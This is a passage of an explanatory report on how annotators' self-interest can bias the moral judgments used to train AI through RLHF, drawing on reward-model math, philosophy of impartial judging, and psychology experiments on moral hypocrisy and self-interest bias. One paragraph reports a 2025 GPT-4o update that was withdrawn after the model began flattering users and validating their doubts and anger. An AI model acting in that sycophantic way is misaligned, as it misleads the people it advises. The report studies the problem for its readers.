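# Self-serving moral judgment in the human feedback that trains AI

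## How moral judgments reach an AI system, and how motives can bend them

Companies that build AI chatbots rely partly on people's judgments to decide how the chatbots should answer. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's choices between answers the model produced. The best-known way to use those choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer.

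Many of these choices concern clarity or length, but some are moral, such as whether an answer is fair to someone absent from the conversation, excuses a wrong, or helps someone do harm. Psychologists have found that people often judge such matters more leniently when the verdict benefits them, and seldom notice that they do this.

In this report, a judge is a person whose moral judgment helps to train, evaluate or oversee an AI system. A model that scores outputs in a person's place is an AI grader, not a judge. A stake is anything the judge gains or loses from the verdict: money, saved effort, self-image, an advantage for the judge's group, or treatment by a future system.

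### From the judge's screen to the model

In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot that her roommate misread the electricity bills for a year and overpaid her by $300, which she has kept. The user asks whether she has to say anything. The model drafts two answers. Answer *a* advises her to tell the roommate and offer to return the money. Answer *b* points out that the roommate could have checked the bills and tells the user she can let it go. A judge reads both and picks one.

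In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows several screens for collecting judgments: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. He reports that almost everyone reduces the comparison to a winner and a loser before training on it. This step removes most of the information about how strongly the judge felt.

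The developer then fits a reward model to a large pile of such comparisons. This is a second model, usually a language model with an extra layer on the end, and it gives any answer a single score. The standard recipe comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in a few steps. Give every answer a positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers *a* to *b* is the strength of *a* divided by the two strengths added together. Now write each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)). The result is:

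P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer *a* at 1.8 and answer *b* at 0.8. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. So the reward model predicts that roughly 73 judges in 100 would choose *a*. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.8 and 100.8 would give the same result.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picks *a*, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the judge picks *b*, it is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the adjustment pulls the two scores towards each other. The data include the judge's choice but not the reason for it, so picking *b* out of a considered moral view, by a slip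 of the mouse or to excuse one's own past produces the same entry.

The last step uses the scores to train the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, collects its responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The usual objective, in Lambert's notation, is the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. At this stage the reward model can score answers without a judge, including answers to prompts that no judge ever saw, so any pattern it learned from the roommate case can also affect advice about unpaid tips and borrowed tools.

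Human comparisons are seldom the only influence on an AI system's training. OpenAI says the qualities its reward signals are meant to measure include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users like the answer, and that the signals' relative weights shape the result. A bias in one signal therefore matters in proportion to its weight, which outsiders usually can't see.

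### Who supplies the judgments in late 2026

The largest developers now publish short descriptions of their training data. These descriptions mention several kinds of judge, but none shows how many moral verdicts came from each kind.

Companies still pay human judges, called annotators, to compare or label AI outputs. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety document that accompanies a release, the AI company Anthropic describes hiring workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behavior).

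Users also supply judgments through user feedback, the ratings they give to answers to their own questions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that chats may go into training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allows it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states more broadly that interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex may train the model, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It doesn't single out ratings, but OpenAI has used them. In April 2025 it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. Social sycophancy is a model's excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image.

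Domain experts have a less clear role in moral questions. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data on real-world knowledge work, but this task involved making examples more than judging them. Outside evaluators come closer to judging, since Anthropic uses their findings in its risk assessments and launch decisions.

Company staff contribute their own judgments at several points. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend time with each new model before release and form an impression of whether it behaves well, which the company calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have also contributed text to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and anyone at the company can propose a change. Anthropic may train on data from its employees' use of internal models.

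Public panels are the newest and smallest arrangement. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with those of an AI grader applying the Model Spec, found agreement about 80 percent of the time, and used some of the disagreements to revise the Spec. The panel's judgments therefore reached the models through a written rule, after staff had decided which proposals to accept. Motives can influence both the panelists' rankings and the staff's decisions.

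### How a motive bends a judgment

Research on motives in reasoning still commonly starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

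Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people a reason to avoid errors without making any single answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgment to others. People given such goals generally think harder. In the studies Kunda reviewed, they relied less on first impressions, and they used ethnic stereotypes less when grading essays. The warning helped when it came before people saw the information, but had no effect when it came afterwards. Thinking harder did not help when people had no better method to fall back on, and in one experiment it made judgments worse because people gave weight to irrelevant details that a hastier person would have skipped.

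Directional goals influence judgment through memory. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university recalls her successes more readily than her failures, and may come up with a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Everything she recalls may be true, but she doesn't realize that her search was lopsided. Kunda uses the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state. People feel that they followed the evidence, but a different wish would have brought different evidence to mind and perhaps led them to the opposite conclusion.

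People can't simply believe what suits them, which matters for anyone collecting their judgments. Kunda argues that people try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they succeed. When they face strong arguments against that conclusion, they often give in.

In motivated moral reasoning, the same process steers people towards the moral conclusion they want. Two related terms are narrower. Self-interest bias is judging another person's wrongdoing more leniently because one benefits from it, as the user's boyfriend might if the $300 paid for their weekend away. Moral hypocrisy is wanting to appear moral, to others or to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In experiments, the term also covers judging oneself more leniently than others for the same act, as the user would if she kept quiet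 about the $300 but would be furious if her roommate did the same.

### Why moral questions leave room

If people can reach the conclusions they want only when they can justify them plausibly, motives should bend judgment least where a question has a checkable answer. A judge who stands to gain money by believing that 17 times 24 is 500 still can't persuade herself that it is. Developers, however, turn to human preferences largely where no such check exists. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two poems about a goldfish is better, and OpenAI concedes that models often work in areas with no single moral answer that everyone accepts.

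The panel data show how many respectable justifications a rater can have to choose from. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria that OpenAI's panelists rated or wrote, about 15 per prompt on average. One prompt came from a fictional manager who thought women too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, the participants who rated these criteria wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection to discrimination, and also to keep a neutral tone and not scold. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one favored criterion was to leave out moral commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

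Any judge has to decide how much weight to give such criteria. If he has a stake in the outcome, he can notice which answer suits him, and the criterion that favors it can then seem more important to him in that case. He doesn't have to invent a criterion, because reasonable people hold both.

Instructions can limit how annotators judge responses or leave the choice to them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers explaining that in 2022 they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". This has advantages if the aim is to learn what people think, but it also leaves the justification for each judgment entirely to the crowdworker.

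Applying this to annotation is an inference from Kunda's general account of reasoning, which predates RLHF by decades. The accuracy experiments she describes also gave people no reason to prefer one answer, so they don't show how asking for care affects someone who stands to gain from a particular judgment.

### Telling motive apart from everything else

A single lenient verdict is weak evidence of self-serving judgment. Kunda recounts that in the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. In their view, people drew flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. The same doubt applies to any single annotation. A judge in the roommate case who picks answer *b*, which lets the user keep the money, may simply be following beliefs they already held.

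His choice may be motivated moral reasoning. Years ago he kept quiet about a similar overpayment, and answer *a* would mean he owes somebody money. He sincerely explains that adults should check their own bills, but he would have picked *a* if he didn't remember that overpayment.

An error in a judgment may be noise. For example, a judge who meant to pick one option may hit the button for the other at the end of a long shift. Slips like this fall on both sides, so with enough judges they largely cancel. Directional bias is error that leans the same way across judges, so averaging more of them does not remove it.

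Ignorance is another possibility. He skimmed the conversation and thought the roommate had agreed to pay more because she had the bigger room. Show him the line he missed and he changes his mind. (Ignorance can lean one way too, if a confusing prompt misleads everybody alike, so a shared lean is not by itself a sign of motive.)

Or he honestly disagrees. He thinks a chatbot shouldn't press people to revisit small private money matters, and he would still think so if he had more facts or if he were the roommate who had lost the $300. It would be a mistake to treat this judge as biased because he holds a minority opinion.

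Finally, he may be misreporting strategically, knowingly giving a judgment he does not hold to change the result. He thinks *a* is the better answer, but he expects to use the finished chatbot himself and would like it to be lenient with him. He and the first judge may have much the same stake, but he knows he is misreporting. Hiding how the answers will be used could therefore remove his reason to misreport, but it would not correct a judge who is protecting his self-image and believes his own explanation.

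These can mix. A judge who wants *b* to be right may read the conversation less carefully for facts against it, and then his motive is partly the cause of his ignorance. Asking for reasons won't distinguish a motivated judge from an honest dissenter, because both can give the same ones. It is more useful to change who benefits while keeping the act the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

### The order of work

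Anyone who must collect moral judgments, or decide whether to trust them, should first settle what the judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's own judgment, annotators who supply evidence, and annotators who have some authority to decide. The distinction matters because a personal stake that would make someone's evidence less credible may also entitle that person to a say in the decision. The next step is to identify each judge's stakes, since an annotator on piece rates and a user asking about her own conduct stand to gain different things. They should then test whether the verdicts shift with those stakes, and whether the shift survives averaging and training and changes the model's answers. They should choose a remedy last, because it depends on the cause. A clearer prompt helps a judge who misread the case, but it may not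 change the verdict of one who once kept the money himself.

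## Deciding what the judgments are for

Whether a rater's self-serving judgment is an error depends on what the rater was supposed to do, which developers seldom write down. A landlord who sides with landlords makes a mistake if his job is to say what a neutral person would say, but not if his job is to speak for landlords.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne, distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgments. In the first, extension, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the second, evidence, they give the developer independent reasons to believe something about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they decide as representatives of the wider population, and the developer has reason to accept their decisions even if it thinks they are wrong.

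In a hypothetical case, a tenant tells a chatbot that her heating has been out for six weeks and her landlord has ignored four messages. Answer *a* advises her to withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs, explaining that local law allows this and describing the notice she must give first. Answer *b* advises her to keep paying and write again. The judge, who rents out two apartments and knows neither the tenant nor the landlord, picks *b*.

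### One landlord, three roles

Suppose the developer wants to extend its own view, and its written guide tells the chatbot to help people use their legal remedies. The landlord then has to predict which answer the developer would choose. The developer would choose *a*, so it can overrule him. The correction is the same whatever his motive, though his motive may help predict which other answers he will get wrong.

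OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. As Coyne recounts, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down would-be annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Such a check can't reveal a stake that the developer has. If the company prefers *b* because it fears blame for evictions, the landlord will pass the check.

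Now suppose the developer wants evidence on a factual question, such as whether a tenant who follows answer *a* is more likely to get her heating back or to receive an eviction notice. The landlord may know more about this than most people, but he also gains if chatbots tell tenants to keep paying rent. The developer should discount his judgment without ignoring it. For example, the developer could accept what he says about repair times if others confirm it, but give little weight to his overall preference for *b*.

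Adding more landlords would not help. Coyne notes that developers can sometimes justify majority rule on factual questions with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about independent judges. If three such judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. But if a stake in the outcome lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 35 percent of the time.

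The developer may instead want to know what people in the tenant's town think of the advice. If it asks the landlord what most people there think, his stake may distort his estimate, and the developer should again discount his answer. But his own view counts in full when he is surveyed as one member of a sample, however self-interested he is, because landlords are part of the town and filtering out their interests would misrepresent its opinion. The developer should instead make sure that landlords aren't overrepresented in the sample.

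If annotators' judgments are used as an authority, an annotator's own interest counts too, as one vote among many. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority simply by being an annotator. The annotators must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer probably has to consent, at least implicitly, to giving them a say. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature". OpenAI's public panel fell short of this because staff had the final say.

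Coyne draws different practical advice from each role. The last column applies it to the landlord.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check | How to combine | The landlord's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which answer best fits our policy?" | Compare with the developer's own answers | Usually one winner, with disagreement treated as noise | Overrule it |
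| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, which advice would work better for her?" | Look for agreement among annotators | Usually one winner | Discount it |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | "Would people here find this advice acceptable?" | Do not expect agreement | Keep the percentage on each side | Count it in his own view, discount it in his estimate of others' |
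| Authority | A random, representative panel | "As a representative of the community, should the chatbot give this advice?" | Do not expect agreement | Majority rule as a starting point, subject to fairness | Count it as one vote |

Developers get into trouble when they mix roles. Coyne considers extension and authority inconsistent because a developer can't present annotators as the public's representatives and also remove those who disagree with it, when their authority would have come from their independence. Vague instructions also mix roles, but less visibly. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, his own view or the community's. A landlord in that position could settle on whichever reading favors *b* without noticing that he had made a choice.

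Coyne proposes splitting the task into parts and giving the judgments a suitable role in each. Whether answer *a* states the law correctly is a matter of fact, so the developer needs evidence from people who know the law. Whether its tone would offend people depends on the community. Reasonable people continue to disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage rent withholding at all. If no independent standard settles that question, Coyne thinks either the developer or a representative panel should decide. A developer that decides for itself stays clearly responsible for any harm, but then a few people nobody chose are making the decision. On politically controversial questions, Coyne favors the panel.

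### Why a judge should have nothing to gain

Philosophers had described a good moral judge for the evidence role long before AI was trained on human feedback. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls wanted to find principles for settling conflicts between people's interests. His method was to collect judgments on many cases and then look for principles that would reproduce them, which is somewhat like fitting a reward model. He was therefore careful about which judgments to include.

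Rawls starts by defining a competent judge as a person who has normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case. Such a judge looks for reasons on both sides and will reconsider his opinion. He knows, or tries to know, his own emotional and moral leanings and makes a conscientious effort to allow for them. He also has what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, either from having experienced them or from imagining what they mean to the people who have them. He gives each interest the care he would give his own.

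Competent people can still judge badly in bad conditions, so Rawls adds requirements for a "considered judgment". The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the decision, such as punishment for deciding one way. As far as possible, he must also not stand to gain from it "in any immediate and personal way". Rawls sets these two conditions because "fear and partiality are recognized obstructions in the determination of justice." The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. He must feel certain, and other competent judges must reach the same judgment in similar cases. Rawls also excludes hypothetical cases and judgments that a person reaches by consciously applying an ethical principle. The second exclusion avoids circularity, because he wanted to use the judgments to test principles.

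Rawls's rule about gain applies to particular judgments, not to the people who make them. He objects to defining competence by class or race as a mark of ideology, and nothing in his account makes a landlord a worse moral judge in general. The landlord could be an excellent judge of the case of the roommate who kept $300. Even on rent, his direct experience counts towards the sympathetic knowledge Rawls asks for.

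It is less clear whether the landlord's judgment on the tenant's question passes Rawls's test. She isn't his tenant, so his gain is neither immediate nor certain. But Rawls says he designed the test to exclude judgments in which people must weigh the merit of one of their own interests, and a landlord deciding whether tenants should withhold rent is weighing one of his. Given that purpose, he shouldn't judge this question.

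Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) sets a standard that no actual judge could meet. It holds that a moral claim is true or false depending on how an ideal observer would react. According to a reference page from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, has unlimited power to perceive and imagine, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise normal. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because it would be circular to explain moral truth by the reactions of an observer who already knew it.

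No developer can hire such an observer, and critics ask how anyone could find out what one would think. But the list is still useful to a developer choosing judges, because it includes qualities besides having no stake. A judge who has never rented or owned a home, and can't picture six weeks without heating, has no stake in the tenant's case but may still judge it badly.

### Whether people may press their own interests

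Voters don't have to pass Rawls's test. A tenant's vote for rent control counts even if she cast it to save money. Someone who thinks of annotators as voters can argue that their self-interested judgments should count too. People who have to live with a chatbot's answers have some claim to influence them. They may also notice harms that others miss. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, which holds that often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. On a subject like rent, excluding everyone with a stake would also leave a developer with hardly anyone to ask, because almost every adult is a tenant, an owner or a landlord.

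Voting for an answer is different from judging it morally better. A landlord who votes for *b* because *a* could cost him $900 a month has a good reason for his vote, and he can cast it without claiming that the tenant would be wrong to withhold her rent. To judge *b* morally better is to say that it is better with everyone's interests taken into account, and the fact that the $900 is his can't by itself make *b* better in that sense.

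Rawls treats an interest as a claim that someone puts before a body of judges, who then weigh it. A landlord, for example, can present his claim but can't be one of the judges. The judges can be impartial in this sense without ignoring interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes merely formal impartiality, which a coin toss over an heirloom would satisfy, from moral impartiality, which may require adequate consideration of everyone's claims.

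Coyne recognizes that a representative who must both seek the truth and speak for constituents may struggle because the two roles seem to conflict. He takes a possible solution from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares representatives to jurors. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because jurors are picked at random. The comparison supports the landlord only in part, because courts also excuse jurors who have a stake in the case.

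The reply is strong on questions that have an independently correct answer, such as whether the advice will get the tenant evicted. It is weaker on questions that don't, because a fair vote may be the best way to settle them. Coyne says choosing a role is effectively a metaethical question, meaning one about what moral claims are and what could make them true. Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree on that, but they can avoid collecting judgments as votes and then using them as verdicts.

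Because a click on *b* doesn't show which of the two the landlord meant, a developer could ask two questions instead. It could first ask landlords and tenants what people like them would lose under each answer. It could then show their replies to judges who have no stake, or who don't know which side they would be on, and ask which answer is better overall.

### Judges who approve of their own bias

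A simpler idea is to keep the landlord and ask him to set his interests aside, as Rawls's competent judge would. This assumes that people will notice their own biases and want to get rid of them. Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" suggests that many won't notice. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that some people notice their bias and approve of it.

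In two surveys, researchers first asked 347 American adults about propositions such as "God exists" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". Participants rated how strongly their evidence supported each one, whether they believed it, and whether believing it would, for example, make them more helpful to others. When people thought their evidence didn't favor a proposition, they believed it only 17 percent of the time. That rose to 43 percent for the fifth of beliefs they rated most morally valuable, and they generally felt justified in believing them. Expecting a belief to make life easier or make them better liked had no such effect once the researchers accounted for moral value.

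The next experiment produced the bias under controlled conditions. Cusimano and Lombrozo gave 1,070 people a description of one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston, which used similar methods. One found that white customers tipped more than others, and the other found no difference. Some participants read the results, while others read only the methods and aims. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the study that found a difference at 3.84 if they hadn't read its results and at 3.49 if they had. Ratings of the other study were nearly the same in both groups.

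The researchers then asked participants how much they had been influenced by their views on whether it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by race. People who had read the unwelcome result reported more influence than those who had read only that study's aims (4.24 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale). Answers to a parallel question about sex, which played no part in the results, did not vary in the same way, so a wish to look virtuous doesn't fully explain the difference. Across all the groups, 74 percent said their moral views had influenced them by the right amount.

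In a third experiment, with 700 people, 53 percent accepted the finding of a racial difference and 70 percent accepted the finding of no difference. People usually think others are more biased than they are, but those who declined to accept the racial difference said that respect had influenced them about as much as it had influenced other participants. Participants still saw more bias from wishful thinking in others than in themselves. A fourth experiment asked 800 people about research on puberty blockers for adolescents. Whether they accepted a result depended partly on which mistake they thought would do more harm, and over three-quarters said they had given each of these worries the right weight.

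Cusimano and Lombrozo studied moral motives and beliefs about facts, not money or moral verdicts, so applying their results to the landlord takes some guesswork. He will probably deny that his motive affected him if he thinks of it as saving $900 a month. But if he thinks of it as keeping one's contracts or protecting small owners from ruin, he may freely admit that it did and see nothing to correct, even though the same $900 could be behind it.

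Telling him he is biased could therefore fail in either case. Cusimano and Lombrozo expect people who feel justified in a bias to resist attempts to remove it. They suggest persuading people of the value of impartiality instead, but knew of no study that had tried this. They also caution that letting morality influence belief is not always a mistake, since it can be reasonable to demand more evidence for a conclusion that would do harm if false.

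Telling the landlord which role to take at least avoids an argument about whether his principles are good. A developer that wants its own policy applied can tell him to choose the answer that fits the policy, even if he thinks the policy is unfair to landlords. He may still misread the policy in his own favor, but the developer can check his choice against it, which it could not do if it had only told him to be unbiased.

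## How much a personal stake changes moral judgment

The size of the self-serving effect in moral judgment depends heavily on how psychologists measure it. Some studies ask participants to judge their own actions, much as a user does when she asks a chatbot about her behavior and then rates the answer. Other studies ask participants to judge a stranger whose wrongdoing earned the participants money. Judging a stranger is closer to annotation, because annotators usually have no part in the case they judge but may still gain from a particular verdict.

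### Judging one's own conduct

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues gave people an easy opportunity to be unfair. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, by the philosopher Maureen Sie (2015), describes the procedure. Each participant divided two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket for a chance at $30, and the other was dull and earned nothing. She decided alone, behind a closed door. The experimenters told her that she would never meet the other person, who would not learn that anyone had made a choice.

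*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports that 16 of 20 participants in the first experiment took the better task, although only 1 said afterwards that this was moral. Sie adds that, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 9 meant morally right, those who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4. So most participants acted selfishly, but they didn't judge themselves especially leniently.

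Participants judged themselves more leniently once they had a way to look fair. In the next experiment, the researchers told participants that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left them a coin they could flip. Of 20 participants, 10 flipped it, and 9 of those 10 took the better task. A fair coin would favor the person flipping it at least that often in only about 1 in 100 such experiments, so some participants almost certainly ignored the result. Those who took the better task after flipping rated their choice 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

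Some of the people who flipped the coin did win, and their honest high ratings could have raised the average. Others might have confused which side stood for which task. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) ruled out that confusion by using a clearly labeled coin, and people who flipped it still got the better task more often than chance would predict. The researchers also secretly watched participants, so they could tell the cheats from the honest winners. Sie gives the cheats' average rating as 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping. *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) also found no support for honest winners as the explanation for the higher ratings.

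People who went through the motions of a fair procedure but disregarded its outcome still rated their choice more than a point and a half more moral than people who skipped the procedure. An annotator who fills in a fairness checklist and then picks the answer he wanted anyway might feel similarly reassured, although Batson's team did not test this.

When the researchers hung a mirror on the wall to make participants more aware of themselves, those who flipped the coin divided the tasks fairly. Among those who didn't flip it, 62 percent took the better task, down from about 90 percent. But the mirror helped only if the researchers had mentioned fairness beforehand. Without that reminder, participants moved their standards closer to their behavior, and 4 people in a group of 14 said the most moral choice was to give oneself the better task, a view Batson's team had not come across in earlier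 trials. Four people are too few to conclude much from, but the timing of a warning also mattered in Kunda's review.

It is unclear whether the cheats believed their own ratings. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies with a total of 320 people. In one, people agreed to let a supposedly fair coin settle their payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. Batson's participants may likewise have given the ratings they wanted the experimenters to see. That would be closer to strategic misreporting than to motivated moral reasoning.

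Sie raises a more basic doubt about whether Batson's participants did anything wrong. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up dropped groceries and both notice an expensive bracelet within reach. It would be awkward for one of them to grab it, because the other has an equal claim. But if one person gets there first and sees it alone, she doesn't owe a share to a helper who arrives a moment later, though it would be kind to offer one. Batson's participant is somewhere between these cases. She happened to be the one who got to choose, and she never meets the other person. The experimenters mentioned fairness, which may have suggested that the two had equal claims. Participants who gave themselves a middling rating could then have meant that they could have been more generous, rather than that they broke a rule they accept.

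Whether taking the easy task is acceptable shouldn't depend on who took it. Researchers can therefore avoid Sie's objection by comparing how people judge their own act with how others judge the same act by a stranger.

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno made this comparison with a similar choice of tasks. According to Northeastern University (2007), where they worked, about 88 percent of participants gave themselves the easy task instead of using a fair random procedure. These participants judged their own choice more mildly than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. The two groups can't have differed much in character, because nearly everyone who had the chance took the easy task.

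The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes their follow-up in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008). In it, 93 percent took the easy task, and some participants had to remember seven digits while they rated how fairly they had acted. These participants judged themselves as harshly as observers judged someone else. Schwitzgebel points out that if people excused themselves automatically, they would still do so while their minds were busy. It seems that people first see their own act much as they would see anyone's, and then need some effort to excuse it. DeSteno, quoted by Northeastern University (2008), drew the same conclusion.

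More recent results complicate this account. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, asked 150 Chinese students to rate how acceptable everyday misdeeds were when they or someone else had supposedly committed them. Students in the comparison group rated their own misdeeds 0.50 points more acceptable than someone else's. The gap was only 0.03 points among students who had to memorize a complicated string of letters and numbers, but 1.01 points among those who had first done a tiring color-naming task. In a second experiment with 208 students, the gap was wider after unpleasant pictures than after neutral ones, and memorizing a string no longer reduced it.

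The differences between Sun's groups are unusually large, and each group had at most 50 people, so other researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it. Still, the results give no reason to hope that annotators who are tired or who spend their day reading violent material will judge themselves more harshly.

People don't always favor themselves. *Other-serving double standards* reports three studies in which 1,019 people judged imagined misdeeds by close friends and romantic partners more leniently than their own.

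### Judging one's own group

Valdesolo and DeSteno also told some participants that the stranger who took the easy task shared a trivial characteristic with them. These participants judged the stranger no more harshly than they judged themselves. If this were generally true, an annotator might be lenient toward almost anyone who seemed slightly like him.

A larger test did not support the claim. The original experiment had 76 participants. Claire Robertson, Madison Akles and Jay Van Bavel, in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024), registered their plans and then repeated it online with 610 Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants estimated the number of dots on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labeled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Next, either the participant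 or someone else decided who would spend 8 minutes spotting differences between pictures and who would spend 20 minutes on hard logic problems.

Participants who had given themselves the easy task generally thought that members of the other group assigned the tasks just as fairly as they had. Only people who identified strongly with their new label favored their own group. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as "failed". The result also casts some doubt on the gap between how people judge themselves and how they judge others, at least for this choice of tasks.

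The results were different for real political groups. In the team's second experiment, 606 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, judged people from the other party as less fair than people from their own, even though the tasks had nothing to do with politics. The difference did not depend significantly on how strongly participants identified with their party.

In *Moral Tribalism*, Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke (2020) studied how nationality affects moral judgment. In their first experiment, 185 Polish and British participants read an invented news story about a pub owner, in Poland or England, who threw out customers from the other country after somebody else had started an argument. A second experiment tested 404 British participants. In both, only people who scored high on "collective narcissism", the belief that one's group is great and that others fail to appreciate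 it, were more lenient toward actions that favored their own nation. Ordinary identification with the nation did not have this effect.

In a later experiment, the researchers asked 711 Americans about President Trump's decision to remain an ally of Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Collective narcissism predicted their moral judgments of the decision especially well when the researchers had drawn attention to the national interest.

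A developer therefore has little reason to distrust an annotator for sharing a minor trait with the user. Political allegiance deserves more attention, even when the conversation isn't about politics. Nationality may matter too, but a list of annotators' nationalities wouldn't show whose judgment is affected.

### Judging a stranger who brings a gain

The evidence is stronger for self-interest bias, in which someone else does wrong and the judge profits. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014), people watched someone break a rule or cheat for gain. The observers judged this much more leniently when they also gained from it.

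In an experiment at a Polish university library, a librarian dealt with students who came to pay fines for overdue books, averaging 12 to 15 złoty. The librarian either collected the fine or broke the rules by waiving it, at random. Shortly after the students left, someone working for the researchers gave them a survey about university services that mixed three moral ratings of the librarian with questions about chairs and internet speed. Students whose fine had been waived rated the librarian 6.22 out of 7 on average for being honest, fair and proper, compared with 5.30 from students who had paid a librarian who followed the rules.

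The ratings alone don't show the effect of the gain, because the two librarians did different things and waiving a fine may simply look kind. In a companion paper, *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior* (2014), Bocian and Wojciszke compared the 40 students with 44 others who only read a detailed description of one of the encounters and said how they would answer the survey if it had happened to them. These readers predicted the reverse, giving 5.07 to the librarian who waived the fine and 6.11 to the one who collected it. Students who only read about the encounter cared about the rule, but those who had just kept their money did not seem to mind that the librarian had broken it.

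Bocian and Wojciszke conclude that people are unaware of the bias, but their comparison shows only that people don't foresee it. They did not ask the students who had kept their money whether keeping it had influenced their ratings.

A later experiment better isolated the effect of the observer's gain. In *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust*, Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2016) told students they would watch another participant through a webcam. That participant, who was working with the researchers, had five minutes to solve ten sums without help. After four sums, she either carried on or used her phone's calculator. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, either for her alone or for the observer as well, so the six answers she got by cheating could bring the observer $3. The analysis covered 113 students.

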